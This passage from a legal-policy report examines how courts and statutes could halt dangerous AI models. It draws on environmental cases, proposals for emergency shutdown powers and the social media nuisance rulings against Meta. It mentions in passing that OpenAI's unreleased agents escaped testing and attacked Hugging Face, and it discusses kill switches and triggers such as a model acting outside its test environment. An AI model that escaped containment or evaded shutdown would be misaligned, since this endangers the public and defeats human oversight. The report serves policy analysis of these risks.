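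Critics of judicial risk decisions can point out that Lord had excellent advice and still went further than the court's own experts. But their neutral testimony also helped the appeals judges see the limits of the evidence, which would have been much harder with only the parties' witnesses. The appeals court also made a risk decision when it let the plant run, accepting a possible cancer risk for several years to protect jobs and iron production. That decision was probably reasonable on the evidence, and the litigation achieved what years of official conferences had not.

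Later research has not fully settled who was right. A study of 68,000 Minnesota iron miners linked dust containing needle-like fibers to mesothelioma, a rare cancer, according to Safety+Health's *Study links iron mining to mesothelioma*. But the miners breathed the dust at work, so the study does not show that Duluth's drinking water was harmful.

The courts in *Reserve Mining* could also rely on pollution laws with measurable limits, including one of 30 milligrams of suspended solids per liter of discharge. The appeals court upheld the fines in 1976 because the waste had discolored the lake in violation of the permit. It rejected the lower court's view that "reasonable medical concern" was enough to show a violation. A judge in an AI nuisance case would have no comparable limit to apply and would have to rely much more on disputed predictions.

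### Heckler: ordering a study instead of judging the danger

In September 1982 two scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, asked for permission to spray crops with genetically engineered bacteria. The natural bacteria help ice form on leaves. The scientists had removed the gene responsible and hoped the altered bacteria would displace the natural ones and protect the plants from frost. The spraying would have been the first government-approved release of a genetically engineered organism to be carried out.

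The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had to approve the experiment because it funded the university's genetic research. Its advisory committee supported the first proposal 7–5, with two abstentions. After the scientists cut the number of sites from six to one, the committee supported the revised proposal 19–0. The Foundation on Economic Trends, led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, then sued with other groups under the National Environmental Policy Act. The act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them.

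In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984), Judge John Sirica said the court was not "competent to address the host of scientific issues" involved. He still halted the experiment that May, about a week before it was due to start, because the NIH had not prepared an environmental assessment. He also barred the NIH from approving any similar release.

In 1985 the appeals court upheld the order against the Berkeley experiment but lifted the wider ban. Judge J. Skelly Wright (1985), in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*, noted that the committee's minutes dealt with the possible spread of the bacteria in one sentence, taken almost word for word from the scientists' own proposal. The committee wrote that few bacteria would travel and that natural processes would limit their survival, but it did not address what those few might do. The court did not find the bacteria dangerous,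 and the experiment could go ahead once the NIH had properly assessed it.

This kind of order avoids most of the objections to judges deciding technological risk. A judge without scientific training can see whether an agency has considered an obvious question, and the agency's experts still decide whether the experiment is safe. The order also ends once the agency has considered the question. But it can cause a long delay, as Judge George MacKinnon warned in a separate opinion. He complained that the plaintiffs had ignored the NIH's invitation to comment and then held up an experiment with organisms much like those already living in the fields.

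Lindow did not plant treated potatoes until April 29, 1987, more than four and a half years after the original application. The EPA (1985) had approved field tests of similar bacteria by a company, Advanced Genetic Sciences, in November 1985, and a federal judge upheld the permit the following March, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). On April 23, 1987, a state judge refused to stop the company's test, finding "no credible evidence" that it could cause harm. The company sprayed a small strawberry patch in Brentwood, California, the next day.

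*Testing The Future* (Baskin, 1987) reported that no problems had appeared by the end of the Brentwood test. Baskin blamed the delay partly on the lawsuits, but also on disarray among federal agencies, opposition from people near the test sites, and the company's premature use of the bacteria on rooftop trees. Meanwhile, both Lindow and the company ran outdoor tests of frost-resisting bacteria they had made by older methods, such as chemical mutation. Those methods were cruder and less predictable, but largely unregulated. The law thus held back the newer technique but not the older ones, which closely matches Huber's complaint.

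The courts had to act before anyone knew the result, so the bacteria's apparent harmlessness does not show that requiring an assessment was wrong. The better criticism is that a one-site experiment should not have taken so many years to assess. A judge who orders a study of an AI system could reduce the delay by setting a deadline and specifying in advance what the study must cover.

A court could not easily copy the *Heckler* order in an AI case. The environmental statute applies to federal agencies, and the judges could stop the university only because it needed the NIH's approval. Sirica left private companies' experiments alone where the NIH reviewed them voluntarily. OpenAI does not need a federal agency's approval under that statute to test a model on its own computers. The Supreme Court has also made such orders harder to get. In a 2010 case about genetically engineered alfalfa, it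 held that judges may not presume that an inadequate environmental review justifies an injunction. In 2025 it told them to defer more to agencies on what a review should contain.

A state judge might reach a similar result by making an outside assessment a condition of an abatement order. Florida's request to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent oversight comes close to this. The judge would have to decide who counts as independent and what an adequate assessment includes, but not how dangerous the next model is. In *Heckler*, federal regulations had already settled much of what an adequate assessment includes.

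## The argument for court orders under a statute written for emergencies

Anthropic, one of the developers the nonprofits are suing, has asked for a law that would let courts stop its models. In an October 15, 2026, letter to California Governor Gavin Newsom, the company wrote that the government "should be able to ask a court to block" a model if a review shows it to be seriously dangerous, according to *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* (Rozen, 2026).

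Supporters of an emergency statute can accept much of the criticism of nuisance suits. They want legislators to decide in advance which dangers justify an order and who may ask for one. A judge would then decide only whether the evidence shows such a danger. California's Attorney General can already claim the presumption from *IT Corp.* through the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), but still has to show that the state will probably win. Showing this would be easier under a statute about dangerous AI models than under a definition of nuisance from 1872.

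### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

Under Anthropic's plan, independent evaluators would report risks to the Attorney General. An Attorney General who saw a near-term risk of catastrophic harm could ask a court to pause the model. The court could stop its release, its use inside the company or further work on it, according to *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites Politico's account of the letter. The power over internal use and further work is important because OpenAI had not released the models behind the July attack on Hugging Face, so a law limited to releases would not have covered them.

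On October 20, OpenAI sent Newsom its own recommendations, which supported shutdown controls and auditors working inside the laboratories, but reportedly not court orders to block risky models. Under OpenAI's approach, a company would have to be able to turn a model off, but no judge could order it to do so. A shutdown control also helps only if someone knows there is a reason to use it, and in July OpenAI learned of such a reason from Hugging Face.

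Anthropic agrees that every leading developer should be able to shut down its models quickly, but it warned Newsom that a law focused on "kill switches" could give officials a "false sense of reassurance." The company prefers narrower measures, such as disabling one AI agent or cutting off one customer. That makes sense for most incidents, since turning off a whole model also cuts off customers who have done nothing wrong, but narrower measures do not help when the danger comes from the model itself.

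Anthropic's position has changed since 2024, when it asked California legislators to narrow the state's power to act against developers before any harm had occurred. The company would also benefit from a statute that required a hearing. In June 2026 the federal government forced it to withdraw two models without going to court, and a hearing would let it contest the evidence before having to withdraw a model. This interest does not make the proposal a bad one, because OpenAI and every other developer would get the same hearing.

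### What the governor's experts recommended

Newsom had asked for advice in State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18. The order gave the state's Government Operations Agency until November 16 to consult national experts and report on possible changes to AI safety law. One question was whether to require a kill switch for frontier models, which an independent organization would regularly test. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, points out that the idea came from a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

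The governor published the recommendations on November 18. They would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Four outside experts advised on the report, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office.

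Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) explains that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Developers would also have to show that they can shut down their models and report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

The experts thus went further than Anthropic. Anthropic's plan lets the model keep running until the state persuades a judge to stop it, whereas the experts' recommendations would let officials stop it first and require the company to go to court to get it back. If a court needs two weeks to decide, the public faces two more weeks of risk under Anthropic's plan, while the company loses two weeks of business under the experts' recommendations.

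None of this was law as of December 5, 2026. California's legislators were due back on December 7, when they could introduce bills. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to work with them to enact "real shutdown authority."

### Three older statutes with an emergency trigger

Congress has written emergency powers of this kind into statutes on consumer goods, chemicals and waste. Each statute lets the government go to court without first proving that the defendant broke a regulation. This would be especially useful for AI, since a new model may be dangerous in a way no existing rule covers.

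Section 12 of the Consumer Product Safety Act covers a product that presents an "imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness, or severe personal injury." Only the Consumer Product Safety Commission can sue under it. The court can order whatever temporary or permanent relief is necessary to protect the public, including a recall, and can have the goods seized. In December 1987 the federal government sued the makers of all-terrain vehicles under the section, and they agreed the same day to stop selling three-wheeled models. The commission had voted to bring the case about a year earlier, so a suit over an "imminent" hazard can still take a long time to file.

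Section 7 of the Toxic Substances Control Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sue over a chemical that presents an "imminent and unreasonable risk of serious or widespread injury to health or the environment." Congress defined a risk as imminent if the injury is likely to happen before the EPA could finish an ordinary rule to prevent it. If a rule would take three years, an injury likely to occur in two years counts. Since 2016 the EPA has had to leave costs out when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable.

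The definition would suit AI well because it judges urgency by how quickly the regulator can act. But it assumes a regulator with the power to make rules, and no regulator yet has that power over frontier AI.

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, which governs waste, has the lowest threshold of the three. Under section 7003, the EPA can issue orders itself or sue anyone who has contributed to the handling or disposal of waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment to health or the environment." Since 1984, section 7002 has let any person bring a similar suit. A private plaintiff must usually give 90 days' notice and cannot sue if the EPA is diligently pursuing its own case.

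### What the word "may" changes

When Congress passed the waste act in 1976, section 7003 applied only to waste that "is presenting" an imminent and substantial endangerment. In 1980 Congress changed those words to "may present." The government still has to prove its case on the balance of probabilities, but it now only has to prove that a serious danger may exist, not that anyone will probably be hurt.

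The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained the difference in *Maine People's Alliance v. Mallinckrodt* (2006). A chemical plant in Orrington, Maine, had released mercury into the Penobscot River for years. Two environmental groups sued a former owner under section 7002. After a trial, the judge found that the mercury might endanger people and wildlife and ordered the company to pay for a scientific study of the river.

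The company appealed, arguing for a stricter test. The appeals court upheld the order, reasoning that "may" and "endangerment" both refer to chances, so a "reasonable prospect of future harm" was enough if the threat was near-term and the harm potentially serious.

Suppose evaluators convince a judge that a new AI model has a 20 percent chance of helping someone carry out a mass poisoning within months. The government would lose under a statute that requires the harm to be likely, because 20 percent is less than half. It could win under a statute that uses "may" if the judge considers 20 percent a reasonable prospect. The First Circuit did not say how large the chance must be. The evaluators would still need good evidence for their estimate, so a company could defeat a case based on guesswork.

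The word "imminent" limits the government's advantage. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a restaurant company cleaned up oil-contaminated soil and then sued the previous owners for the cost. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim because the statute requires a threat that exists now, even if its effects come later. A plaintiff could use the same distinction to argue that a model with dangerous abilities is a present threat even if nobody has misused it. That argument would be harder to make about a model that a company has not begun to train.

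A low threshold in the statute also may not be enough for a preliminary injunction in federal court. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), a labor case, the Supreme Court held that judges must apply the usual four factors unless Congress has clearly told them not to. Under *Winter*, the government would then have to show that irreparable harm is likely, even if the statute requires only that harm may occur. A federal AI bill would need to state expressly which test applies to emergency orders.

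The choice of verb in an AI statute could therefore decide cases. Anthropic's letter refers to a model that "poses" a serious risk, which is closer to "presents" than to "may present." A court could read that wording as requiring the state to prove that the risk exists, not just that there is reasonable suspicion of it.

*Mallinckrodt* also shows that these cases can be slow. The groups sued in 2000, but a court did not approve a settlement until 2022. The settlement required the company to pay at least $187 million toward the cleanup. The lower threshold helped the groups win, but it did not speed up the science or the negotiations.

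### Whether these statutes could reach software

The waste and chemical statutes almost certainly cannot be used against an AI system. A running AI model is not discarded material, and the chemical statute defines a chemical substance by its molecular identity, which a model does not have. The EPA could, however, use the chemical statute against a dangerous compound that an AI system had designed.

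Whether the consumer product statute covers AI systems is a closer question. The statute covers an "article" made or distributed for consumers to use, and its parts. Software that controls a toy or a household robot could count as a part. A chatbot on a website is harder to describe as an article, although Judge Conway allowed ordinary product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed in *Garcia*.

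Even if a court accepted that ChatGPT is an article, the statute would not cover the unreleased models in California's case. The statute also concerns death, illness and personal injury, so the commission could not rely on stolen data or damaged servers alone.

Some software is already subject to emergency powers because of what it operates. In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors company, effective immediately, three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The DMV could act without a court's permission because the state already required a permit to put the cars on the road. Developers need no such permit to train or test a frontier model.

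### Whether AI laws let anyone stop a model before harm

California nearly enacted a power like the one Anthropic now wants. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to build in "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before training the largest models. It would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction before the harm occurred. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it would curtail innovation, CalMatters reported.

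He signed a narrower law, SB 53, the following year. An analysis for the California Assembly calls it "a very light-touch approach" based on transparency. Large frontier developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, or face civil penalties, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*. They must also send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in using their models internally, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains. The state might therefore learn about a dangerous model, but SB 53 does not expressly empower it to have a court stop that model.

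The UCL might fill part of the gap. SB 53 penalizes a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. If a company promised to pause at a certain level of risk and then continued, the Attorney General could argue that this was an "unlawful" practice and ask a judge to enjoin it. This would work only against a company that made a clear promise, and it might encourage companies to promise less.

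New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and let the attorney general seek an injunction. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that ban and made the act similar to California's SB 53. The attorney general can still use an older statute, Executive Law section 63(12), to seek injunctions against repeated illegal acts in business. As in California, however, the illegal act would normally be a failure to report or to follow a framework.

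Most proposals in Congress would let officials act before a court rules. Rozen reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in the House in July 2026, would let officials order companies to shut down models that endanger human life or the economy. In September, a bipartisan group of senators discussed a bill that would let the government block a release and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. Anthropic is also circulating its own draft federal bill, which would give the Commerce Department a role like the one Anthropic proposes for California's Attorney General.

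Three more proposals from the autumn would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They are the SAFE AI Act, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act, which three House members outlined on November 19, would create an emergency power over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger," according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. Schiff's bill would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

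| Law or proposal | Status on December 5, 2026 | Who could stop a model before harm? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | A court, at the Attorney General's request |
| SB 53, California | In force | Nobody under an express power |
| RAISE Act, New York | In force from January 2027 | Nobody under an express power |
| Anthropic's plan for California | Proposed in a letter | A court, at the Attorney General's request |
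| Recommendations to Newsom | No bill yet | State officials |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed in the House | Federal officials |
| Senate proposal of September | Under discussion | Federal officials, subject to a challenge in court |
| SAFE AI, FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts | Proposed | The federal government |

So it is easier for California and New York to punish a developer for hiding a danger than to stop the danger. This helps explain why Bonta is using nuisance law and the UCL against OpenAI.

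### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to immediately restrict foreign access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing national security. Mythos was especially capable in cybersecurity. Anthropic withdrew both models and did not restore them until July 1. The department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of goods, software and technology to foreigners, and it did not have to persuade a judge first.

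Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary procedures for challenging a federal agency in court. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the department's powers, but it may not be able to challenge the order just because the evidence was weak. The June order was very fast, and these limits also made it hard to challenge in court.

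Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported that technology leaders had asked the administration to lift the ban, saying it had taken the best models from people defending computer networks "without any real risk to justify it." Earlier that month, Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organizations. Josh Kamdjou, who runs an email security company, also opposed the restriction but thought later models might do enough harm to justify one.

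The signatories had an interest in getting the models back, and the government may have had secret evidence. Under a statute like Anthropic's, the government would have had to show any such evidence to a judge, in private if necessary, and the company could have answered it. Export controls can keep a model from foreign customers, but they are a poor tool against an American company whose own tests are putting other Americans' computers at risk.

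### How such a power could fail or be misused

Anthropic's plan relies on evaluators to raise the alarm, but evaluators could come to depend on the industry they are supposed to check, a problem known as capture. Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluation nonprofit METR, told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. To address this, Anthropic proposes that developers pay into a state-run fund instead of paying auditors directly. Newsom's experts suggested that the state consider choosing which auditor examines which company, and that it revoke the licenses of auditors who lose their independence.

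These measures would help with evaluators but not with the official who decides whether to sue. In June 2026, California agreed to make Claude, Anthropic's AI system, available to all state agencies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership*, 2026). There is no evidence that the agreement has influenced the Attorney General, but a state that depends on a model has a reason not to ask a court to stop it. The waste act addresses this problem by letting private people sue when officials do not. An AI statute could do the same, with a notice period of a few days instead of 90, but allowing more plaintiffs would lead to more weak cases.

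False alarms could be common even with good tests. Suppose evaluators examine 200 models a year and one is dangerous. If their test detects a dangerous model 90 percent of the time and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones, it will probably flag the dangerous model along with about ten safe ones. If every flagged model were stopped automatically, most of the stopped models would be safe. This is a good argument for a hearing, where a company can show that its model was wrongly flagged.

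A company wrongly ordered to stop might also be unable to recover its losses, since California does not require the state to post a bond for a preliminary injunction. Legislators could limit those losses by making the first order expire after a week or two unless the state produces more evidence.

Bureau of AI, a trade site on AI risk, objects that the emergency powers proposed in November do not specify what evidence would trigger them. It recommends observable signals, such as a model acting outside its test environment. Precise triggers would give companies fair warning and leave less to a judge's opinion. But a list written in 2026 could easily omit the danger that matters in 2028. A broad phrase like "serious risk" could cover new dangers, but the judge would have to decide which ones qualify, so legislators can only partly answer the doubts about judges assessing new technology. The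 best compromise is probably a short list of specific triggers plus a general one that requires stronger evidence.

An official could also use the power to punish a company for political reasons. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to remove restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and on March 26 a federal judge temporarily blocked the designation, according to The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026). The dispute shows how a government could use a security power against a developer it had quarreled with, although the designation was not a safety order. This is also a reason to prefer Anthropic's version to the one Newsom's experts recommended, because under Anthropic's version a judge would examine the official's reasons before the model stopped.

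Finally, each state might write its own trigger for halt orders. Illinois already goes beyond California and New York by requiring independent audits, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI models cybersecurity and reactions from the Trump administration*. Differences in reporting rules mostly mean extra paperwork for the companies, but the strictest state's halt order would in practice apply nationwide, even if a judge elsewhere had refused to stop the same model.

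A single federal statute could avoid such conflicts by sending every request to one court. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors chose otherwise, and Representative Sara Jacobs described their proposal as a floor to which states could add stronger protections. California could still act if federal officials did not, but companies would remain at risk of conflicting orders.

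## Whether a digital product can be a public nuisance: the social media cases

On August 6, 2026, a New Mexico judge held after a trial that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance. That makes the social media litigation the best available test of whether nuisance law applies to software. Like ChatGPT, these platforms run on their owner's computers, and the owner can change them for every user at once. Judges had already disagreed about similar nuisance claims by school districts, and none of their rulings binds the San Francisco court that is hearing the AI suits.

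### The school districts' theory

Seattle's public schools sued the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube in January 2023. More than a thousand other districts later brought similar suits. They argue that:

1. the companies designed their platforms to keep young people online for as long as possible, with features such as endless feeds and constant notifications;
2. this design caused compulsive use, which led to anxiety, depression and lost sleep among students;
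3. schools had to hire counselors, deal with fights and threats that began online, and give up teaching time;
4. the result is an interference with public health and public education, which the companies should pay to abate.

The companies' strongest objection is to the third step, because a school district's loss comes from an injury to the student, not to the district itself. If a district can recover for that loss, a hospital, an employer or a police department might be able to as well.

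### Two judges in California

Federal courts can send similar cases from around the country to one judge for the stages before trial, a procedure called multidistrict litigation. The federal social media cases went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland. Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court took charge of the cases in California's state courts.

In June 2024 Kuhl dismissed the school districts' claims before her because she considered their losses, which derived from injuries to students, too indirect. Gonzalez Rogers reached the opposite conclusion. In October she allowed most of the districts' negligence claims to proceed, and in November she largely refused to dismiss their nuisance claims. She accepted that a mental health crisis among students could be an interference with public health, although it had nothing to do with land.

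Kuhl's concern about limits is a good reason for caution when a plaintiff wants its own expenses repaid. It applies much less to a state attorney general, who sues on behalf of the public and does not need to show that the state itself lost anything. Bonta could therefore accept Kuhl's reasoning and still pursue OpenAI.

Gonzalez Rogers chose the schools of Breathitt County, Kentucky, for the first trial of a district's claims and scheduled it for June 2026. A verdict or settlement there would bind only the parties to that case. A Los Angeles jury had already found against Meta in March 2026, in a suit by a young woman who said she became depressed after getting hooked on Facebook and Instagram. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Meta to appeal $567M ruling in New Mexico child mental health case* reports that her claim was for negligence. The verdict therefore did not test nuisance law.

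### How the judges treated Section 230

Both judges had to decide whether Section 230's protection for other people's posts also covers a platform's design, and they first did so in 2023, in suits by individual users. Kuhl let a negligence claim go forward because the plaintiffs alleged that the features were harmful whatever content a user saw.

Gonzalez Rogers considered each feature separately, and later took the same approach to the school districts' claims. She asked whether a company could fix the alleged defect without changing how it publishes other people's posts. A company could fix weak parental controls, poor age checks and filters that alter a user's face this way, so the plaintiffs could sue over them. But she held that Section 230 barred claims over endless feeds, recommendation algorithms, and the lack of default limits on how long or when a child could use the platform. The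 companies could still be liable for failing to warn about the dangers of a protected feature.

Several higher courts have also distinguished claims about a product's design from claims about its content. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed a suit over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. In 2025, the Nevada Supreme Court let a claim over TikTok's addictive design proceed. The Third Circuit went further in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about a ten-year-old girl who died after the app recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to her. The court treated the algorithm's recommendations as TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 does not cover.

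*Anderson* would help someone suing over a chatbot, since a chatbot's answer is more clearly the company's own work than a recommended video is. But the same reasoning would strengthen the company's argument that the First Amendment protects the answer, because it treats the answer as the company's own expression.

### The verdict against Meta in New Mexico

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta on December 5, 2023, for public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act. Meta moved the case to federal court two weeks later, but it returned to state court. The judge, Bryan Biedscheid, split the trial in two. A jury would decide whether Meta had misled the public, and he would then decide the nuisance claim.

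The jury heard evidence from February 2 to March 24, 2026. It found 75,000 violations of the act and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The jurors had to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used a platform because Meta had not properly informed them of its risks, according to the *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court. A California judge who counted violations this way would arrive at a much larger penalty for OpenAI than one who counted loss-of-control incidents.

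### Why the judge found a nuisance

The second phase ran from May 4 to May 22. Meta's lawyers compared the company to a factory that pollutes the air. They argued that a court could order the factory to stop its emissions and clean up existing harm, but could not close it or interfere with what it produced. Biedscheid adopted the comparison and used it against Meta, treating the platforms as the factory, posts and advertising as its product, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as its pollution.

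Biedscheid also used the comparison to answer the argument that many private injuries do not make a public one. Smoke harms people outside the factory, and he found that the harm to children likewise spread to schools, hospitals and the police. Witnesses described children sleeping in emergency room hallways while they waited for a psychiatric bed, and officials said every school superintendent in the state had reported problems with social media. As a separate ground, he held that Meta had directly injured public health and safety. He cited a 1940 New Mexico case, which did not involve land, holding that an unskilled person practicing medicine could be a public nuisance.

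Causation was harder to prove. Zachary Ward, a witness for the state, estimated that 21 percent of New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 with at least one mental health concern would not have had it without social media. Meta's experts replied that studies had not definitively established that social media causes such harm. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh the surveys, experiments and clinical experience together.

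That was a reasonable way to decide a civil case, where the state only has to show that its account is more likely true than not. But Ward's estimate covers social media as a whole, and American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more than Instagram. Biedscheid dealt with this by following *ConAgra*, the California lead paint case, under which a company that substantially contributes to a nuisance is liable even if others contributed too.

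The judge rejected Meta's Section 230 defense, holding that the state was suing over design and not over other people's posts. The New Mexico Department of Justice calls this the first judgment to reject that defense. The California rulings had only let claims go forward.

### What he ordered and refused

The state lowered its demand from $3.7 billion when the nuisance phase opened (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*) to $953 million by June (Koch, 2026, *New Mexico seeks massive penalty from Meta*). Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into an abatement fund, including $420 million for treatment.

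| What New Mexico wanted | What the judge decided | His main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A fund based on a 15-year plan | A fund for five years | A longer plan would pay for harm that does not yet exist |
| Strict age verification | Better age prediction, and proof of age from users who seem to be under 13 | Federal privacy law limits what Meta may collect from children |
| Changes to recommendation algorithms | Refused | The request was vague and probably conflicted with Section 230 and the First Amendment |
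| Measures against autoplay and infinite scroll | Refused | The same legal problems, and rivals would keep the features |
| A ban on end-to-end encryption | Encryption stays off Instagram but may continue on Facebook | Few teenagers in the state use Facebook |
| An independent monitor | Refused; Meta must report twice a year | The state did not define the standards to be monitored |

He did order substantial changes for users under 18 in New Mexico. Meta must limit these users to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, hide "like" counts by default, and stop most notifications at night and during school hours. It may not recommend their accounts to adults.

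Section 230 mattered more to the remedy than to liability. Biedscheid found that autoplay and infinite scroll helped to make the platforms addictive, but he restricted neither. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) quotes psychologist Sophia Choukas-Bradley, who was disappointed because those features play "a very important role" in problematic use. Biedscheid's 90-hour limit could also be challenged on appeal, because Gonzalez Rogers had held that Section 230 bars claims over the lack of time limits.

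Meta said it would appeal. Torrez expected the appeal to take "months, if not years," according to News From The States, and planned to ask for payment in the meantime. The five-year period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond, so the ordered changes may not reach New Mexico's teenagers for a long time.

### The August 2026 settlement

A larger case settled before a verdict. Dozens of states sued Meta in October 2023, and a trial on four states' claims opened before Gonzalez Rogers on August 18, 2026. Eight days later Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion.

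Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, describes the main terms, which last ten years:

- Teenagers may spend no more than two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined.
- By default, they cannot use either platform between midnight and 6 a.m.
- Meta turns off their notifications during school hours unless a supervising parent changes the setting.
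- They can choose a chronological feed that is not personalized.
- Meta hides "like" counts from them and blocks filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
- Meta must get better at identifying children under 13 and teenagers who claim to be adults.

The Illinois Attorney General's Office says an independent auditor will evaluate the changes for five years. The states got the kind of outside check that Biedscheid had refused three weeks earlier, and a tighter time limit than his. A company can agree to terms that a judge might have no power to impose. Calvert reports the criticism that the First Amendment would have barred legislators from enacting some of these terms.

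The settlement also addresses competition, which had troubled Biedscheid. Meta will pay about $5.3 billion of the money only if Google and TikTok adopt similar time limits, night blocks and age checks, and each pay about as much into the same fund. A state settling with OpenAI could use the same kind of condition to get other AI developers to accept similar terms, if it could credibly threaten to sue them.

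The agreement does not decide any question of nuisance law, because the states had sued under consumer protection statutes and federal children's privacy law. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* explains that the agreement leaves open the claims of school districts and injured individuals. Gonzalez Rogers also did not have to decide whether Section 230 would have allowed her to order the time limits if the states had won.

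### What carries over to AI

The New Mexico judgment helps the AI plaintiffs most on the question of whether public nuisance law covers digital products at all. Biedscheid found that harm that begins on a company's servers can become public when schools, hospitals and the police have to deal with it. The finding supports Florida's claim about ChatGPT more than California's claim about OpenAI's testing, which would need evidence of a burden on public services or on networks that everyone uses.

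He also ordered Meta to prevent its AI chatbots from having romantic or sexualized conversations with users under 18 in New Mexico, and to stop adults there from using the chatbots to simulate such conversations with a minor. Meta had expressed surprise that people did not use the chatbots as instructed, but Biedscheid found that it should have expected mischievous and malicious use. The same reasoning would weaken OpenAI's defense that it is not responsible for what criminals do with ChatGPT.

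This order differs from the others because it concerns a model's behavior. Meta can hide a "like" count by changing a setting, and anyone can check that it has done so. A model's behavior comes from training, and developers cannot yet guarantee that a model will never produce a forbidden kind of answer. A judge enforcing the order would have to decide whether one bad conversation in a million is contempt even if the developer took reasonable precautions. An order about OpenAI's test networks would resemble an order to hide "like" counts, since a court can specify isolation and monitoring without predicting what an agent will do.

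His refusals show the problems the nonprofits could face. He rejected the proposed changes to Meta's algorithms because they were not "objective and measurable," and AI developers could make the same objection to a ban on "more capable" models. He also declined to put one company at a serious disadvantage to its rivals. The nonprofits partly avoid that problem by suing five developers, but Florida and California have each sued only OpenAI. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out may therefore narrow the remedy even if it does little to prevent liability.

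The greatest difference is the kind of harm. New Mexico could show that its adolescent suicide rate was 31 percent higher in 2019–2023 than in 2009–2013, and then argue about the cause. Nobody can produce such figures for a catastrophe that has not happened. New Mexico law allows an injunction against a threatened nuisance, but only where harm is "highly probable" and not "merely uncertain or contingent." Amodei's estimate of 25 percent would not meet that standard even if a judge accepted it as accurate. California could more easily meet the standard by proving that OpenAI's agents are likely to escape again.

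Biedscheid's order covers only New Mexico, and Meta can probably identify users there from their internet addresses. A developer could restrict a chatbot state by state in the same way, but it cannot train a model safely for only one state.

### How long it took

Biedscheid issued his judgment two years and eight months after New Mexico sued. The multistate case took two years and ten months to produce the first court-enforced limits on Meta's conduct that were not under appeal. Those limits came more than three and a half years after Seattle filed its complaint. If California's suit against OpenAI moved at New Mexico's pace, judgment would come in July 2029.

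Litigation can change conduct before a judge orders anything. Biedscheid found that Meta had significantly improved its protections for teenagers during the case, and he barred it from weakening the minimum protections in his order without permission from the state or the court. A similar order against OpenAI could make its voluntary safeguards permanent. That would address the concern raised by OpenAI's pause in training, which the company ended when it chose.

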